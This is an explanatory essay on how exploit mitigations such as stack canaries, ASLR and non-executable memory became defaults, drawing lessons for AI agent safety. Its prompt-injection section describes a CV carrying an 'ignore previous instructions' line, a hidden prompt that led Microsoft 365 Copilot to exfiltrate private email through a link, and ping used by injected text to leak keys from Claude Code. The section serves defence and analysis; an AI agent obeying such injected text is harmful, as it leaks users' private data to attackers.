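# How security research prototypes become default protections, and what that record suggests for AI agent safety

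## What a default protection is, and the steps toward one

An exploit mitigation is a protection that makes a software flaw harder to exploit without removing the flaw. Every current phone and laptop has several switched on, though few owners could name one. Most began as research prototypes or volunteers' patches. Many other prototypes never got past a conference paper, or remain options that hardly anyone selects.

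StackGuard, a 1998 protection against a very common kind of attack on C programs, took eight years to become a default. In *StackGuard*, a retrospective on the project, Cowan recounts that one intern wrote the prototype in a few days, so writing the code was not what caused the delay. The prototype was a patch of fewer than 100 lines to GCC, the free compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) on which most Linux software depends. Microsoft released the same defence in its own compiler in 2003, and Ubuntu, a popular Linux distribution, turned it on for its users in October 2006.

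### Memory corruption, kernels and proofs

C and C++ programs do not automatically check that data fits the space set aside for it. Suppose a program copies a 200-character name from the network into a buffer, a stretch of memory, that has room for only 64 characters. The extra characters overwrite whatever lies next to the buffer. On the stack, where a program keeps the working data of the functions it is running, this can include the return address, which is the location where the processor continues once the current function ends. An attacker who chooses the 200 characters can include machine instructions and replace the return address with the location of those instructions. When the function ends, the processor jumps there and runs the attacker's code. StackGuard placed a known value, the canary, between the buffer and the return address when a function started and checked it when the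 function ended. An overflow that reaches the return address will normally have overwritten the canary too, so the check fails and the program aborts.

Other attacks corrupt other parts of memory to similar effect. Erlingsson (2025) writes in *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* that most bugs in C and C++ software can give an attacker full control of it, while only a few bugs in software written in memory-safe languages can. Microsoft and Google attribute up to 70% of the vulnerabilities found in their products to memory errors, according to *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024). Rewriting the most important C and C++ code in a safer language would remove the cause of the problem, but Erlingsson expects that to take a decade or more. Mitigations are meant to protect existing code until then, and they have already been needed for a long time.

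Memory corruption is more dangerous in the kernel than in an ordinary program. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It has full access to the hardware and allocates memory, processor time, files and devices to all other programs. If an ordinary program tries to use memory it wasn't given, it triggers a fault, and the kernel can shut it down. On an ordinary computer, nothing above the kernel can stop it in the same way. An attacker who takes over the kernel therefore controls the whole machine, while one who takes over a music player can at first reach only what that program could. Linux and most other widely used kernels are written largely in C, so they are also vulnerable to memory corruption.

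One way to protect a kernel is to prove that it lacks such flaws. A proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that are tried. The person writing the proof writes a specification, which is a mathematical description of what the program should do, and then shows step by step that the code always meets it. For a real program, the proof is far too long for a person to check reliably. In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker verifies each step against a fixed set of logical rules, so readers need to trust the checker rather than the care of the person who wrote the proof. The proof offers no protection where the specification leaves out a property that matters or the hardware does not work as assumed. The kernel seL4 is the best-known product of this approach.

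### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools repeatedly. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary to a file. The model requests an email search, receives the results, requests the full text of a few messages, and finally requests that a file be written. The model only produces output such as text. The agent framework, which is the software around the model, runs the loop, offers the tools, executes the requests and enforces any permissions that apply.

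The agent is vulnerable because the user's request and the contents of the emails reach the model together, as text. Prompt injection is text in data that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. The Record describes a simple version, a CV with a hidden line telling an automated hiring system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. Christodorescu and colleagues recount a more damaging attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which the attacker sent the victim a message containing a hidden prompt. When the victim asked Copilot for something such as a summary, Copilot followed the hidden prompt, searched for private data such as emails, and encoded what it found in a harmless-looking link. If the victim clicked the link, the data went to the attacker.

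Christodorescu and colleagues liken this to code injection after a buffer overflow. The comparison is apt because in both cases input that should have been only data ends up directing the machine. But a processor can mark a region of memory as data and block it from running as code, and a language model has no such marker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, and warns that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. Defenders therefore work at two levels. Model-level defences train or prompt the model to resist injected text, and system-level defences restrict what the surrounding software lets the agent do, whatever text the model has read.

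### What counts as a default

A default protection is active in an unmodified installation, with no action by the user or the developer. An opt-in protection is off until someone turns it on, and an opt-out protection is on until someone turns it off. *SoK* (Ruohonen, 2024), a review of 148 papers on safe defaults, traces the preference for them to a 1975 article by Saltzer and Schroeder, who argued that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it.

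A protection that is on by default can still leave some things unguarded, so we also need to measure its coverage, which is the share of programs, functions or agent actions that it guards. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, once required human approval by default for many shell commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it allowed the network command "ping" without approval. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how an injected prompt could use ping to leak secret keys.

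A protection can be a default in one product and not in another, so these definitions have to be applied product by product. In 2008, for example, stack canaries were a default in Ubuntu but not in Arch Linux, another distribution. In GCC the stack canary is a compiler flag, an option that a developer adds when building a program. GCC's own developers had left it off, but according to Ubuntu's *CompilerFlags*, the distribution has shipped its own copy of GCC with the flag on since release 6.10 (October 2006). Because Ubuntu had altered the compiler itself, the change also affected people compiling their own software, and a poster on the Linux kernel mailing list complained in 2006 that it broke kernel builds. Developers can switch the canary off with another flag, which makes it opt-out. Arch Linux did not use the option as a general setting until August 2011, when its maintainers closed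 the request *Consider enabling GCC's stack-smashing protection (ProPolice, SSP) for all packages* as implemented.

Even in Ubuntu, many functions had no canary. *Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* (2019) explains that the basic flag guards a function only if it contains a character array above a threshold size, 8 characters by default. Ubuntu lowered the threshold to 4 in 2010 and moved to a broader version of the flag in 2014. A version that guards every function has existed all along, but it can make complex programs use much more memory and run much more slowly.

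On Windows, Data Execution Prevention (DEP), which stops the processor from running data as code, is best described as a default protection with partial coverage. Microsoft's *How to determine that hardware DEP is available and configured* lists "OptIn" as the default policy. Under that policy, Windows applies DEP to its own components and services, and 64-bit programs on 64-bit Windows always have it, but an older 32-bit program may run without it unless opted in.

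Some protections need new hardware. Memory tagging, for example, attaches a secret tag to each piece of allocated memory and blocks any access that uses the wrong tag. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a version that is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Other apps get the tagging only if their developers turn it on. According to Apple's *Operating system integrity*, the feature requires an A19 or M5 processor or later, so older iPhones don't have it. Google offers memory tagging on Android to users who join a programme for people at special risk. Memory tagging is therefore a default in the iPhone 17 but not on all iPhones. A claim that a protection is a default should name the product, and often the version, and indicate what the protection covers.

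### Four dates

Four dates mark the way from an idea to a protection that does its job:

- **Prototype:** the first public working version.
- **Available:** the protection is in a widely used toolchain (the compiler and related tools with which developers build software) or product, whether or not it is on.
- **Default:** it is on in a named major product.
- **Covered:** it guards most of what it was meant to guard.

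Adoption lag is always measured from the prototype date to the default date in a named product. For stack canaries, counting from StackGuard in 1998, the lag is eight years for Ubuntu and thirteen for Arch Linux, even though the prototype and the compiler are the same.

The difference between an available protection and a default one is easy to overlook. *A Comprehensive and Cross-Platform Test Suite for Memory Safety* (2021) notes that compilers commonly include a defence but leave it disabled because of performance concerns. A protection can also become a default in stages. Address randomization, which places the parts of a program at unpredictable locations in memory, works fully only if developers compile the program in a special position-independent form. That form slowed programs by 5 to 10% on processors with few registers, such as 32-bit PC chips. Because of this slowdown, according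 to Ubuntu's *Default compiler and linker flags*, Ubuntu first used the form for selected security-critical packages, made it the default on the main 64-bit architectures in October 2016, and extended it to all architectures a year later. Any of these steps could be taken as the date of adoption, but by the definitions above, the default date for Ubuntu on 64-bit PCs is 2016.

The covered date is the hardest to determine because it depends on what one thinks the protection was meant to guard. It also requires a count of what is covered, which often nobody has made.

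### How often people change a default

Defaults matter because people don't seem to routinely go through their settings and switch protections on. The evidence for this is fairly consistent, though weaker than its reputation. Spool (2011), in *Do users change their settings?*, recalls an informal study from the early years of personal computers in which several hundred people sent in their Microsoft Word settings files. Fewer than 5% had changed any of the 150-odd settings. Automatic saving was off, and users whom Spool's team interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a reason for that. In fact, a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as a placeholder, and nobody had ever supplied the real values. Programmers and designers, who also choose the defaults for everyone else, were the exception and had often changed more than 40% of the options.

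A more recent survey supports the same conclusion. *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* (Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 392 people and estimated that 91% of their routers ran with default settings. The respondents were recruited through chains of acquaintances, mostly in China, so the exact figure deserves little weight, and many of them had changed the default password. Ruohonen's review also includes contrary findings, such as a study in which owners of wireless networks frequently changed the configuration, and Ruohonen considers much of the literature's reasoning about human behaviour speculative. People evidently will change a setting they know about and understand, but few exploit mitigations are settings of that kind.

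Professionals behave similarly. *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2015) examined the settings of thousands of customers of a commercial storage system and hundreds of configurations of the web server Apache and the database MySQL. Most people who run such software are system administrators, yet a majority of those studied had set only 6.1 to 16.7% of the parameters, depending on the system. In a separate set of 620 configuration errors, 17.5 to 53.3%, depending on the software, arose because someone had kept a default that did not suit the situation.

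In 2021, Google began automatically enrolling users in two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. These users could already have turned it on themselves but had not. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reports that Google had switched it on for more than 150 million people and that the number of those accounts being compromised had fallen by half. Kim gives no comparison group, so some of the drop may have other causes.

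Developers also inherit defaults, and for exploit mitigations these matter more than anything users do, because a stack canary must be added when the program is compiled. In *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, Yu, Del Nin and colleagues (2022) unpacked more than 10,000 firmware images for routers, cameras, storage boxes and similar devices, and compared nearly three million program files with 34,000 from the desktop distribution Debian. All the devices ran Linux, whose standard build tools had offered these protections for years. Stack canaries were present in 85.3% of the Debian files and 29.7% of the embedded ones. Two manufacturers, QNAP and Synology, accounted for most of the embedded files with canaries, and without them the figure falls to 3.28%. The rates did not clearly improve over time.

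Overhead explains little of this. About 24% of the embedded programs lacked even a non-executable stack, which Yu and colleagues describe as having no overhead, although a quirk of one processor family caused much of that gap. They suggest two other causes. Manufacturers assemble their systems with automated build tools that pick up new protections late, and often use old versions of those tools. They also reuse program files from earlier products or other companies, and cannot protect those files without rebuilding the originals. A manufacturer whose programs lack canaries may therefore never have decided against them.

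## Making a prototype cheap and compatible: stack canaries

A protection that developers inherit from their compiler must not noticeably slow their programs or break them. The stack canary eventually met both conditions, but in a different implementation from StackGuard. That implementation guarded far fewer functions than StackGuard's creators wanted.

### How the check works

On a PC, the stack grows downward in memory, so a function's variables lie below its return address. A program fills a buffer upward, so an overflow moves toward the return address.

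StackGuard modifies the instructions that GCC adds at the start and end of every function so that they place and check the canary. The opening instructions push it onto the stack just below the return address, before the function makes room for its variables. If the closing check fails, the function jumps to a handler that reports the attack and ends the program, since the overflow may have corrupted other data too. In their 1998 paper on StackGuard, Cowan and colleagues put the overhead at seven extra instructions per call.

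The method assumes that the attacker can only write consecutive bytes. An attacker who can write to a chosen address, for example through an unchecked array index, can change the return address without changing the canary. An attacker who knows the canary's value can include it in the right place. The first prototype always used the hexadecimal number DEADBEEF, which Cowan concedes was easy to fake. The team then tried several better values.

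A random canary is a number that the program picks when it starts. It stops any consecutive write by an attacker who doesn't know the number, but an attacker can learn the number by using a second flaw to read the program's memory.

A terminator canary is a fixed, public value made of four characters at which C's text-copying functions stop, such as the null character and the line feed. The attacker's text must contain these characters to pass the check, but they stop the copying before it reaches the return address. It fails against plain memory copies, which don't stop at any character. It can also fail if the program lets the attacker overflow the buffer repeatedly, because later writes can restore the canary after the first has changed the return address.

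The XOR canary was a response to a 1999 attack on the saved frame pointer, a value the program uses to find the calling function's data. StackGuard had left this pointer below the canary, where an overflow could change it without touching the canary. The attacker could then direct the program to a forged stack record containing a return address of the attacker's choice. The XOR canary ties the random number r to the return address a by storing c = r ⊕ a, where ⊕ (exclusive or) compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Before returning, the function computes c ⊕ a′, where a′ is the return address it now finds. The result equals r only if a′ = a. An attacker who forges a record, or overwrites the return address directly, would need to know r to pass this check.

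### The 1998 tests

Cowan and colleagues collected working attacks on eight programs. Seven gave the attacker full control of the machine, and the eighth gave the privileges of a web server. The team recompiled each program with canaries, without changing its source code, and repeated the attacks. All eight failed, but the attacks on the Perl interpreter and SuperProbe failed only because the canaries shifted the layout of memory. Those two attacks overwrote data other than the return address, and adjusted versions gave full control again. Two of the eight vulnerabilities became public only after the team had finished the compiler, so StackGuard had stopped attacks the team could not have designed it for.

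In one test, recompiling only the program umount with canaries did not protect it, because the flaw was in the C library, a collection of common functions that nearly all programs share. The team had to recompile the library too.

The measured overhead depended heavily on the program. In a loop that did almost nothing except call a tiny function 500 million times, canaries made each call 69 to 125% slower. This is close to an upper limit, because the seven instructions take the same time however much work the function does. Ctags, a program that indexes source code, took 80% longer on a small set of files and 42% longer on a large one. GCC, which does more work per call, took 7% longer. Cowan and colleagues considered the overhead acceptable because only programs with administrator privileges needed canaries and such programs use little processor time, but that argument would not have justified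 adding them to every program.

Later measurements showed less slowdown. In a 2003 paper for GCC's developers, Wagle and Cowan report that any slowdown from the second version of StackGuard was within measurement noise for the web server Apache and the remote-login program OpenSSH. They also complain that a rival team had given StackGuard a reputation for slowness by testing it on a sorting program full of function calls.

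The 1998 paper also describes a stronger variant that made the return address unwritable while the function ran. It stopped even the adjusted attack on SuperProbe. But even its faster form made ctags take 11 to 12 times as long. All three major releases of StackGuard used canaries instead.

### From Immunix to OpenBSD

The StackGuard prototype dates from 18 December 1997, when Cowan announced it and published its source code on the security mailing list Bugtraq, a month before presenting the paper. The team used StackGuard to rebuild the Red Hat Linux distribution under the name Immunix. According to *PointGuard* (Cowan, Beattie and colleagues, 2003), it took about six months to get from a compiler that could build applications to one that could build a whole system.

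Immunix showed that ordinary software ran with a canary in every function, but few people used it. Miod Vallat, a developer of the free operating system OpenBSD, recounts in *The story of Propolice* that GCC's developers took little interest either. Vallat suspects portability was one reason. The patch worked only on Intel's 32-bit PC processors, but GCC produces code for many others. It also hooked into parts of GCC that changed substantially over the years, and the team had to rewrite it completely twice.

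Hiroaki Etoh, a researcher at IBM in Japan, wrote a portable version called ProPolice and published a paper on it with a colleague in June 2000. ProPolice inserts the canary at a stage when the compiler's representation of the program is largely the same for every processor. It also rearranges each function's variables so that arrays lie next to the canary, where an overflow is less likely to overwrite the other variables. ProPolice took more than 2,000 lines of code, compared with fewer than 100 for the first StackGuard.

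GCC's developers turned ProPolice down as well. Vallat reports that they found the patch too intrusive and preferred work on bounds checking, which compares every memory access with the size of the array. Bounds checking would stop overflows altogether, but according to Wagle and Cowan, the existing versions for GCC made programs 5 to 30 times slower. Etoh kept updating the patch and submitted it again in May 2001. In that submission, *gcc stack-smashing protector (for gcc-2.95.3)*, Etoh (2001) reported having rebuilt all of FreeBSD 4.2, including its kernel, and Red Hat 6.2.

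OpenBSD took up ProPolice in July 2002, shortly after its developers decided, following a series of security flaws, that they should make bugs harder to exploit as well as remove them. Theo de Raadt, the project's leader, insisted that ProPolice work on all seven processor families OpenBSD then supported before anyone merged it. Etoh logged in remotely to old workstations in Vallat's home and spent the following months fixing bugs that would never have appeared on a PC. On one processor, ProPolice miscalculated stack positions because it didn't recognise some of the instructions that move the stack pointer. It also stored large floating-point numbers in the wrong byte order on machines that put the most significant byte first, and it didn't work properly on 64-bit machines.

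The work missed the deadline for one release. OpenBSD's developers merged ProPolice and turned it on by default on 2 December 2002. The next day, Vallat reported that a calculator program failed on one kind of machine, and Etoh soon fixed that too. On 1 May 2003, Miller announced the first release with ProPolice on by default (*OpenBSD 3.3 released*, 2003). Ordinary programs in that release had canaries, but the kernel did not. Programs on Hewlett-Packard's PA-RISC machines also had none, because the stack grows upward on those machines and ProPolice's layout does not work.

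### Microsoft and GCC

Microsoft's version is a compiler option called /GS. Cowan dates it to 2003 and reports that people who were there recall Microsoft inventing it independently. It must have been public earlier, because Wagle and Cowan cite a Bugtraq message of 14 February 2002 about an alleged weakness in it. When they examined /GS in early 2003, it used the same XOR calculation as the 1999 version of StackGuard.

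Wagle and Cowan were by then proposing a third version of StackGuard as a standard feature of GCC. They had made most of it independent of the processor and returned to terminator canaries, arguing that nearly all stack overflows involved text. They had also moved the canary, because its old position beside the return address interfered with debuggers, a Java compiler and part of the Mozilla browser, all of which examine the stack. The new position also protected the frame pointer.

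Wagle and Cowan disagreed with ProPolice mainly over which functions to guard. ProPolice added a canary only to functions containing character arrays of a certain size. Wagle and Cowan wanted one in every function, citing Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access by default. They argued that picking functions means guessing how attackers will behave, and that an overflow need not begin in a character array. A Bugtraq message in August 2003 gave a simple example from OpenBSD 3.3, where ProPolice added no canary to a function with a 7-byte array and an overflow went undetected.

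The proposed version miscompiled a function in the C library during a rebuild of Red Hat 8, and formal benchmarks were not ready. GCC's developers eventually adopted the ProPolice design. On 20 September 2005, Smojver (2005) told developers of the Linux distribution Fedora that it had been merged, in a message titled *Pro Police stack detector and GCC 4.1*. GCC's release notes for version 4.1 list the overflow check and the reordering of variables. By early March 2006, developers of Gentoo, another distribution, were discussing the new version's options.

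Cowan says ProPolice was chosen because it fitted the newer structure of GCC better. This seems plausible, and it means that the small size of the original patch mattered less than one might expect. A short patch that has to be rewritten when the compiler changes, and adapted for each processor, can take maintainers more work than a long one that works everywhere.

Once GCC included the feature, distributions no longer had to maintain a patch. LinuxSecurity's *stack smashing protection for debian* points out that Debian's development version got it with the new compiler. This made the feature available but did not turn it on by default. Ubuntu turned it on in October 2006 and Arch Linux in 2011. The Linux kernel needed further changes to GCC. GCC's developers accepted those changes for version 4.2 on 27 July 2006, and van de Ven (2006) submitted the kernel patches the next day in *Add -fstack-protector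 support the the kernel*.

### How many functions to guard

Like ProPolice, GCC's regular option, -fstack-protector, looks for character arrays when choosing which functions to protect. The -fstack-protector-all option protects every function, as Wagle and Cowan had wanted. Cook (2014) demonstrates the difference in *-fstack-protector-strong* with a short program that copies data of any length into a structure holding two integers. The structure contains no character array, so the regular option adds no canary and the overflow goes undetected. When compiled with -fstack-protector-all, the program detects the overflow.

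Guarding everything was nevertheless unpopular with kernel developers, who had removed the option years before Cook's 2013 kernel patch. In the message accompanying the patch, Cook (2013) explains that every canary takes up stack space, which adds up when functions call one another many levels deep, as they did in the file system XFS. Kernel stacks are small and cannot grow, so running out of space is serious. Guarding everything also slowed the kernel measurably, though Cook found the slowdown surprisingly low.

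Google's Chrome OS guarded every function for a long time. To recover some of the lost speed, Han Shen of its compiler team wrote a third option, -fstack-protector-strong. It guards a function that contains an array of any type or length, or that stores the address of a local variable or passes it to another function. The idea is that an overflow normally needs an array or an address to start from. The option also guards functions that specify that a variable should be kept in a processor register. Cowan and colleagues had planned a similar optimisation in 1998, five years before Wagle and Cowan argued against guarding only selected functions.

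Cook built a standard 64-bit Linux kernel of 36,110 functions three times, with these results:

| Option | Functions with a canary | Share of functions | Size of the code in bytes | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 11,430,641 | – |
| Regular | 1,015 | 2.81% | 11,468,490 | 0.33% |
| Strong | 7,401 | 20.5% | 11,692,790 | 2.29% |

The growth figures here are the bytes each option adds, divided by the size of the unprotected kernel. The regular option adds 37,849 bytes and the strong one adds 262,149. Cook prints 2.24% for the strong option, which is the result of dividing by the size of the protected kernel. Edge (2014), in *"Strong" stack protection for GCC*, gives 2.4%.

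The strong option thus guards about seven times as many functions as the regular one and adds about seven times as much code, with each canary taking 35 to 37 bytes under either option. At that size, guarding all the remaining functions too would make the code roughly 11% larger than with no canaries. Most of that extra code would go into functions that have no array and never give out the address of a variable, so it would add relatively little protection. For the same reason, the strong option covers more than 20.5% of the functions at risk, although nobody seems to have counted those separately.

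Cook reported no measurable slowdown from the strong option. Ubuntu adopted this broader flag in 2014, according to Beattie's request *Make -fstack-protector-strong the default in gcc 4.9*. The kernel developers were more cautious. Linux 3.14 offered the strong option in 2014, but Edge notes that the default was still no stack protector.

### PointGuard and the criteria for adoption

In 2003 the StackGuard team published another compiler patch, PointGuard, meant to stop many attacks that canaries miss. These attacks overwrite pointers, the stored addresses a program uses to find its data and functions. PointGuard encrypts each pointer by combining it, again by exclusive or, with a secret key the program picks at startup, and decrypts it only when the processor loads it. If an attacker overwrites a pointer in memory, decryption turns the new value into an unpredictable address, and the program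 will probably crash before the attacker gains anything.

Cowan's retrospective calls PointGuard's performance excellent, but the measurements in the PointGuard paper are mixed. With PointGuard, scientific calculations ran anywhere from about 6% faster to 5% slower. Tests of the encryption library OpenSSL ran anywhere from 3.5% faster to 21% slower, and four of the seven slowed by 12% or more.

The worse problem was compatibility. If a protected program passed an encrypted pointer to an ordinary library or to the kernel, the receiving code got a meaningless number. Programmers therefore had to mark every place where protected and unprotected code met. Even a program that only prints "Hello, world" needed two such marks unless someone first adapted the system libraries, which the team had not finished doing. Some existing programs also use the same piece of memory as a pointer at some times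 and an integer at others, and expect a null pointer to read as zero, which it doesn't under PointGuard. Cowan says that the team abandoned the project because these problems were insurmountable, and that address randomization and non-executable memory could do the job instead.

StackGuard also had trouble with libraries, but less than PointGuard, where a partly converted system may not run. A function protected by StackGuard places and checks its own canary without any change to its caller. Protected and unprotected code can therefore run together, and a partly converted system is merely less safe than a fully converted one.

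In *Eternal War in Memory*, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013) ask why so few proposed defences against memory corruption had come into use. They judge a defence by its protection, overhead and compatibility. Protection covers which attacks the defence stops and how often it raises false alarms, which they consider unacceptable in real use. Overhead is mainly added running time, and extra memory use matters less. A compatible defence works without source code changes, lets protected programs use unprotected libraries, and allows developers to compile each library separately.

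"SoK: Eternal War in Memory" reports that defences with a performance overhead above roughly 10% tend not to gain wide adoption, and that some in industry put the limit at 5%. It recommends measuring overhead on programs that keep the processor busy, because time spent waiting for a disk or network hides the slowdown.

Szekeres and colleagues list canaries as having an average overhead of 0%, a maximum of 5% and no compatibility problems. They also say that canaries, together with some similar checks in Windows, give the weakest protection of their kind. In all six recent attacks they examined, the attacker took control without changing a return address, so canaries made no difference. A defence can evidently spread widely while stopping only one kind of attack. The 1998 prototype would have been harder to adopt widely, since its overhead of 42 to 80% on ctags is far above either limit.

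PointGuard fails on compatibility, which Szekeres and colleagues give as the main reason it was not adopted. They add that it uses one key for all pointers, so an attacker who obtains a single encrypted pointer and knows its true value can compute the key. PointGuard's overhead on OpenSSL was also above 10% in most of the tests, so its history doesn't show whether poor compatibility alone can prevent adoption. WIT, a defence that restricts which objects each instruction may write to, is a better example. Its average overhead was about 10%, which Szekeres and colleagues consider low, and they attribute its lack of adoption to poor compatibility.

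The 10% threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb. Szekeres and colleagues derived it by looking back at which defences had succeeded, including canaries, so canaries aren't independent evidence for it. They also relied on overhead figures that each defence's developers had measured on different machines. The criteria also give little indication of how long adoption takes. By 2001 StackGuard had protected several complete releases of Red Hat and ProPolice had protected two complete systems, yet GCC did not include a canary until 2005.

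## Getting a weak version accepted first: address randomization and non-executable memory

Cowan's team dropped PointGuard because they believed address randomization and non-executable memory could replace it. Both reached mainstream systems in versions their own developers called incomplete. The first randomization in the standard Linux kernel moved shared libraries among only 256 positions, and the first non-executable memory in Windows covered little besides Windows itself.

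### Why each protection needs the other

The processor cannot run code from non-executable memory. If the stack is non-executable, a jump to instructions that an attacker has injected there causes a fault and the program ends. But every program already contains code that an attacker can use. The C library includes a function called "system", which runs whatever command it receives. An attacker can point the return address at that function and place a reference to a command where the function reads its argument. This technique, called return-into-libc, requires the function's address but no injected code. That address used to be the same on every machine with the same version of the library.

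Address space layout randomization (ASLR) makes that address unpredictable. Each time a program starts, the kernel puts its stack, its libraries and sometimes the program itself at randomly chosen places in memory. An attack built around a fixed address will then usually jump to the wrong place and crash the program. But randomization alone doesn't stop injected code from running, and an attacker who can inject code doesn't need its exact address. Attackers usually put a long run of instructions that do nothing in front of the code. A jump that lands anywhere in that run continues into the code, so a longer run reduces the number of guesses needed.

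With both protections in place, the processor won't run the padding, and a return-into-libc attack has to guess an exact address correctly. Microsoft's *Understanding DEP as a mitigation technology part 1* (2009) rates DEP, the Windows version of non-executable memory, as generally not robust by itself but very difficult to bypass when combined with ASLR. An attacker who can read the program's memory through a second flaw doesn't have to guess, and can often get past both.

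### From Solar Designer's patch to PaX and OpenBSD

On 12 April 1997, a programmer using the name Solar Designer posted a patch that made the stack non-executable on Linux. PC processors of the time could not mark individual pages (4-kilobyte blocks of memory) as non-executable, but they could limit the range of addresses from which a program ran code. The stack sat at the top of a program's 3 gigabytes of address space, so the patch excluded it by lowering the limit to 2.75 gigabytes. In the announcement, *Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec permission*, Solar Designer (1997) warned that other data areas were still executable and that the patch would stop most but not all overflow attacks.

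Two months later, in *Non-executable stack patch*, Solar Designer (1997) discussed return-into-libc and argued that the patch was still useful because a remote attacker would have to know the exact version of the victim's library. A poster on the Linux kernel mailing list (1997) thought it improved security "only a bit" for the same reason. In August, Solar Designer's *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* presented two working return-into-libc attacks against the patch and a new version that countered them by loading libraries at addresses containing a zero byte. C's text-copying functions stop at a zero byte, as they do with a terminator canary, so an attacker could no longer write the function's address and then its arguments. The library addresses were still the same on every machine.

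Address space layout randomization (ASLR) got its name and first broad design from PaX, a set of security patches for Linux, though the idea is older. PaX's pseudonymous author coined the term in July 2001, according to *ASLR*, a page on isopenbsdsecu.re, a website that critically reviews OpenBSD's defences. PaX could randomize the locations of programs and libraries from August 2001 and of the stack from August 2002. Its design document divides a program's memory into three areas: the program with its heap, the libraries and other mappings, and the stack. Each area moves independently, so an attack that needs addresses in two areas has to guess both. On 32-bit PCs, each area could move within 256 megabytes.

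OpenBSD began with a much weaker version. In August 2001, OpenBSD developer Artur Grabowski added a random offset to the stack, and wrote in the commit message that this gave no "real security" but made generic attacks slightly harder with very little overhead. OpenBSD turned the offset on by default in February 2002 and randomized libraries in version 3.4, released in November 2003.

### The 2005 dispute over the Linux kernel

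Red Hat's developers had meanwhile been working on Exec Shield, a separate patch that approximated non-executable memory on ordinary PC processors. Ingo Molnar added randomization of the stack and libraries in May 2003. Announcing *exec-shield-2.4.21-rc1-C5*, Molnar (2003) acknowledged that PaX and others had already done most of this. He described picking the parts that mattered most and imposed no constraints, and would therefore be uncontroversial. Red Hat shipped the result in its Fedora distribution.

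On 27 January 2005, Arjan van de Ven submitted six patches to the standard kernel, derived from Exec Shield. As van de Ven (2005) explains in *Patch 0/6 virtual address space randomisation*, they randomized the position of the stack within 64 kilobytes and the start of the mapping area, where libraries go, within 1 megabyte. They did not yet randomize the heap or the program itself. Libraries that a distribution had assigned fixed addresses to speed up loading were exempt. The patches randomized the mapping area only for programs marked as not needing an executable stack, so an old program that needed one had neither a non-executable stack nor a randomized mapping area.

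John Richard Moser, who used PaX, called a 64-kilobyte range "trivial to evade". The kernel placed the stack at multiples of 16 bytes, so the range held only 4,096 possible positions. An attacker with 4 kilobytes of padding would have to try about 16 of them, and one with 64 kilobytes would hardly have to guess. Moser pointed out that PaX used a range of about 256 megabytes, which nobody could realistically fill with padding. The patches seemed no simpler than PaX's, so Moser saw no reason to accept less protection.

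Van de Ven agreed that the range was too small. He wanted to get the infrastructure into the kernel and tested first, and considered the numbers "mere finetuning" that could come near the end. Fedora already used a 2-megabyte range for the stack, but this caused trouble in a few unusual cases that needed extra code. Starting at 64 kilobytes kept the first patches simple.

Linus Torvalds, who decides what enters the kernel, rejected 256 megabytes outright for 32-bit machines. A program there has only about 3 gigabytes of addresses, and moving things around in that space breaks up the largest free stretch. Databases such as Oracle and DB2 tended to reserve 2 gigabytes or more in one piece, as van de Ven noted later that day. Torvalds gave a personal example of a program for searching 2.8 gigabytes of email that loaded all of it into memory at once. He preferred many small changes to one large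 one because it is easier to find out which of them broke something. He also argued that people turn off a measure altogether if it is too strict, and compared them to employees who connected modems to their office machines to get around very strict company firewalls.

Fedora's experience supported this. It had started with 8 megabytes of stack randomization and reduced that to 2 because of problems. Media players that loaded Windows video decoders crashed often enough that some users turned randomization off, and Molnar said such Windows code caused by far the most trouble. Fedora had improved its debugging tools, so an earlier worry that crash reports from different users would no longer match proved unfounded.

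PaX never entered the standard kernel, partly because its supporters and the kernel's developers worked badly together. But not every PaX supporter objected to van de Ven's patches. Julien Tinnes of France Telecom, who had first pointed out their resemblance to PaX, wrote that a correct basis mattered more than the number of random bits, because PaX could raise that number with its own small patch.

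### Molnar's argument about worms

Molnar defended the small range with a narrower claim about what randomization was for. Suppose that, without randomization, an attacker can exploit a flaw in a network service with one packet containing 100 bytes of padding. In a message of 28 January, Molnar (2005) calculated that a 2-megabyte range raises the number of packets needed to about 20,000 (2 megabytes divided by 100 bytes), and a 256-megabyte range to about 2 million. Sending 2 million packets takes around 20 minutes over a broadband connection, so someone determined to break into one particular machine would succeed either way.

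A worm, by contrast, copies itself automatically from machine to machine and spreads quickly only if it needs few packets per victim. Having to send 20,000 packets instead of one makes it too slow to be worthwhile. Molnar concluded that randomization does little against local or targeted remote attacks, and mainly increases the work needed for automated remote attacks. On this view, going from no randomization to 2 megabytes matters far more than going from 2 to 256.

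The example was timely, because the Slammer worm had spread in single packets in January 2003. It infected 75,000 database servers, all with the same code, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. But Molnar's figures were for Fedora's range. With the 64 kilobytes that van de Ven had proposed, 100 bytes of padding would leave an attacker about 650 packets to try, and more padding would leave fewer. Molnar conceded that 64 kilobytes was probably too low, though much better than nothing.

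### How many guesses a range buys

Libraries must start at a page boundary, so the 1-megabyte range for the mapping area allows 1,048,576 / 4,096 = 256 positions, or 8 random bits. If the program picks a fresh position each time it starts, every guess has a 1 in 256 chance, and the average number of guesses until one succeeds is 256. PaX's design document gives the chance of success within x guesses, when N random bits are unknown, as

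P(x) = 1 − (1 − 2^−N)^x.

For N = 8 this reaches one half after about 177 guesses and 63% after 256.

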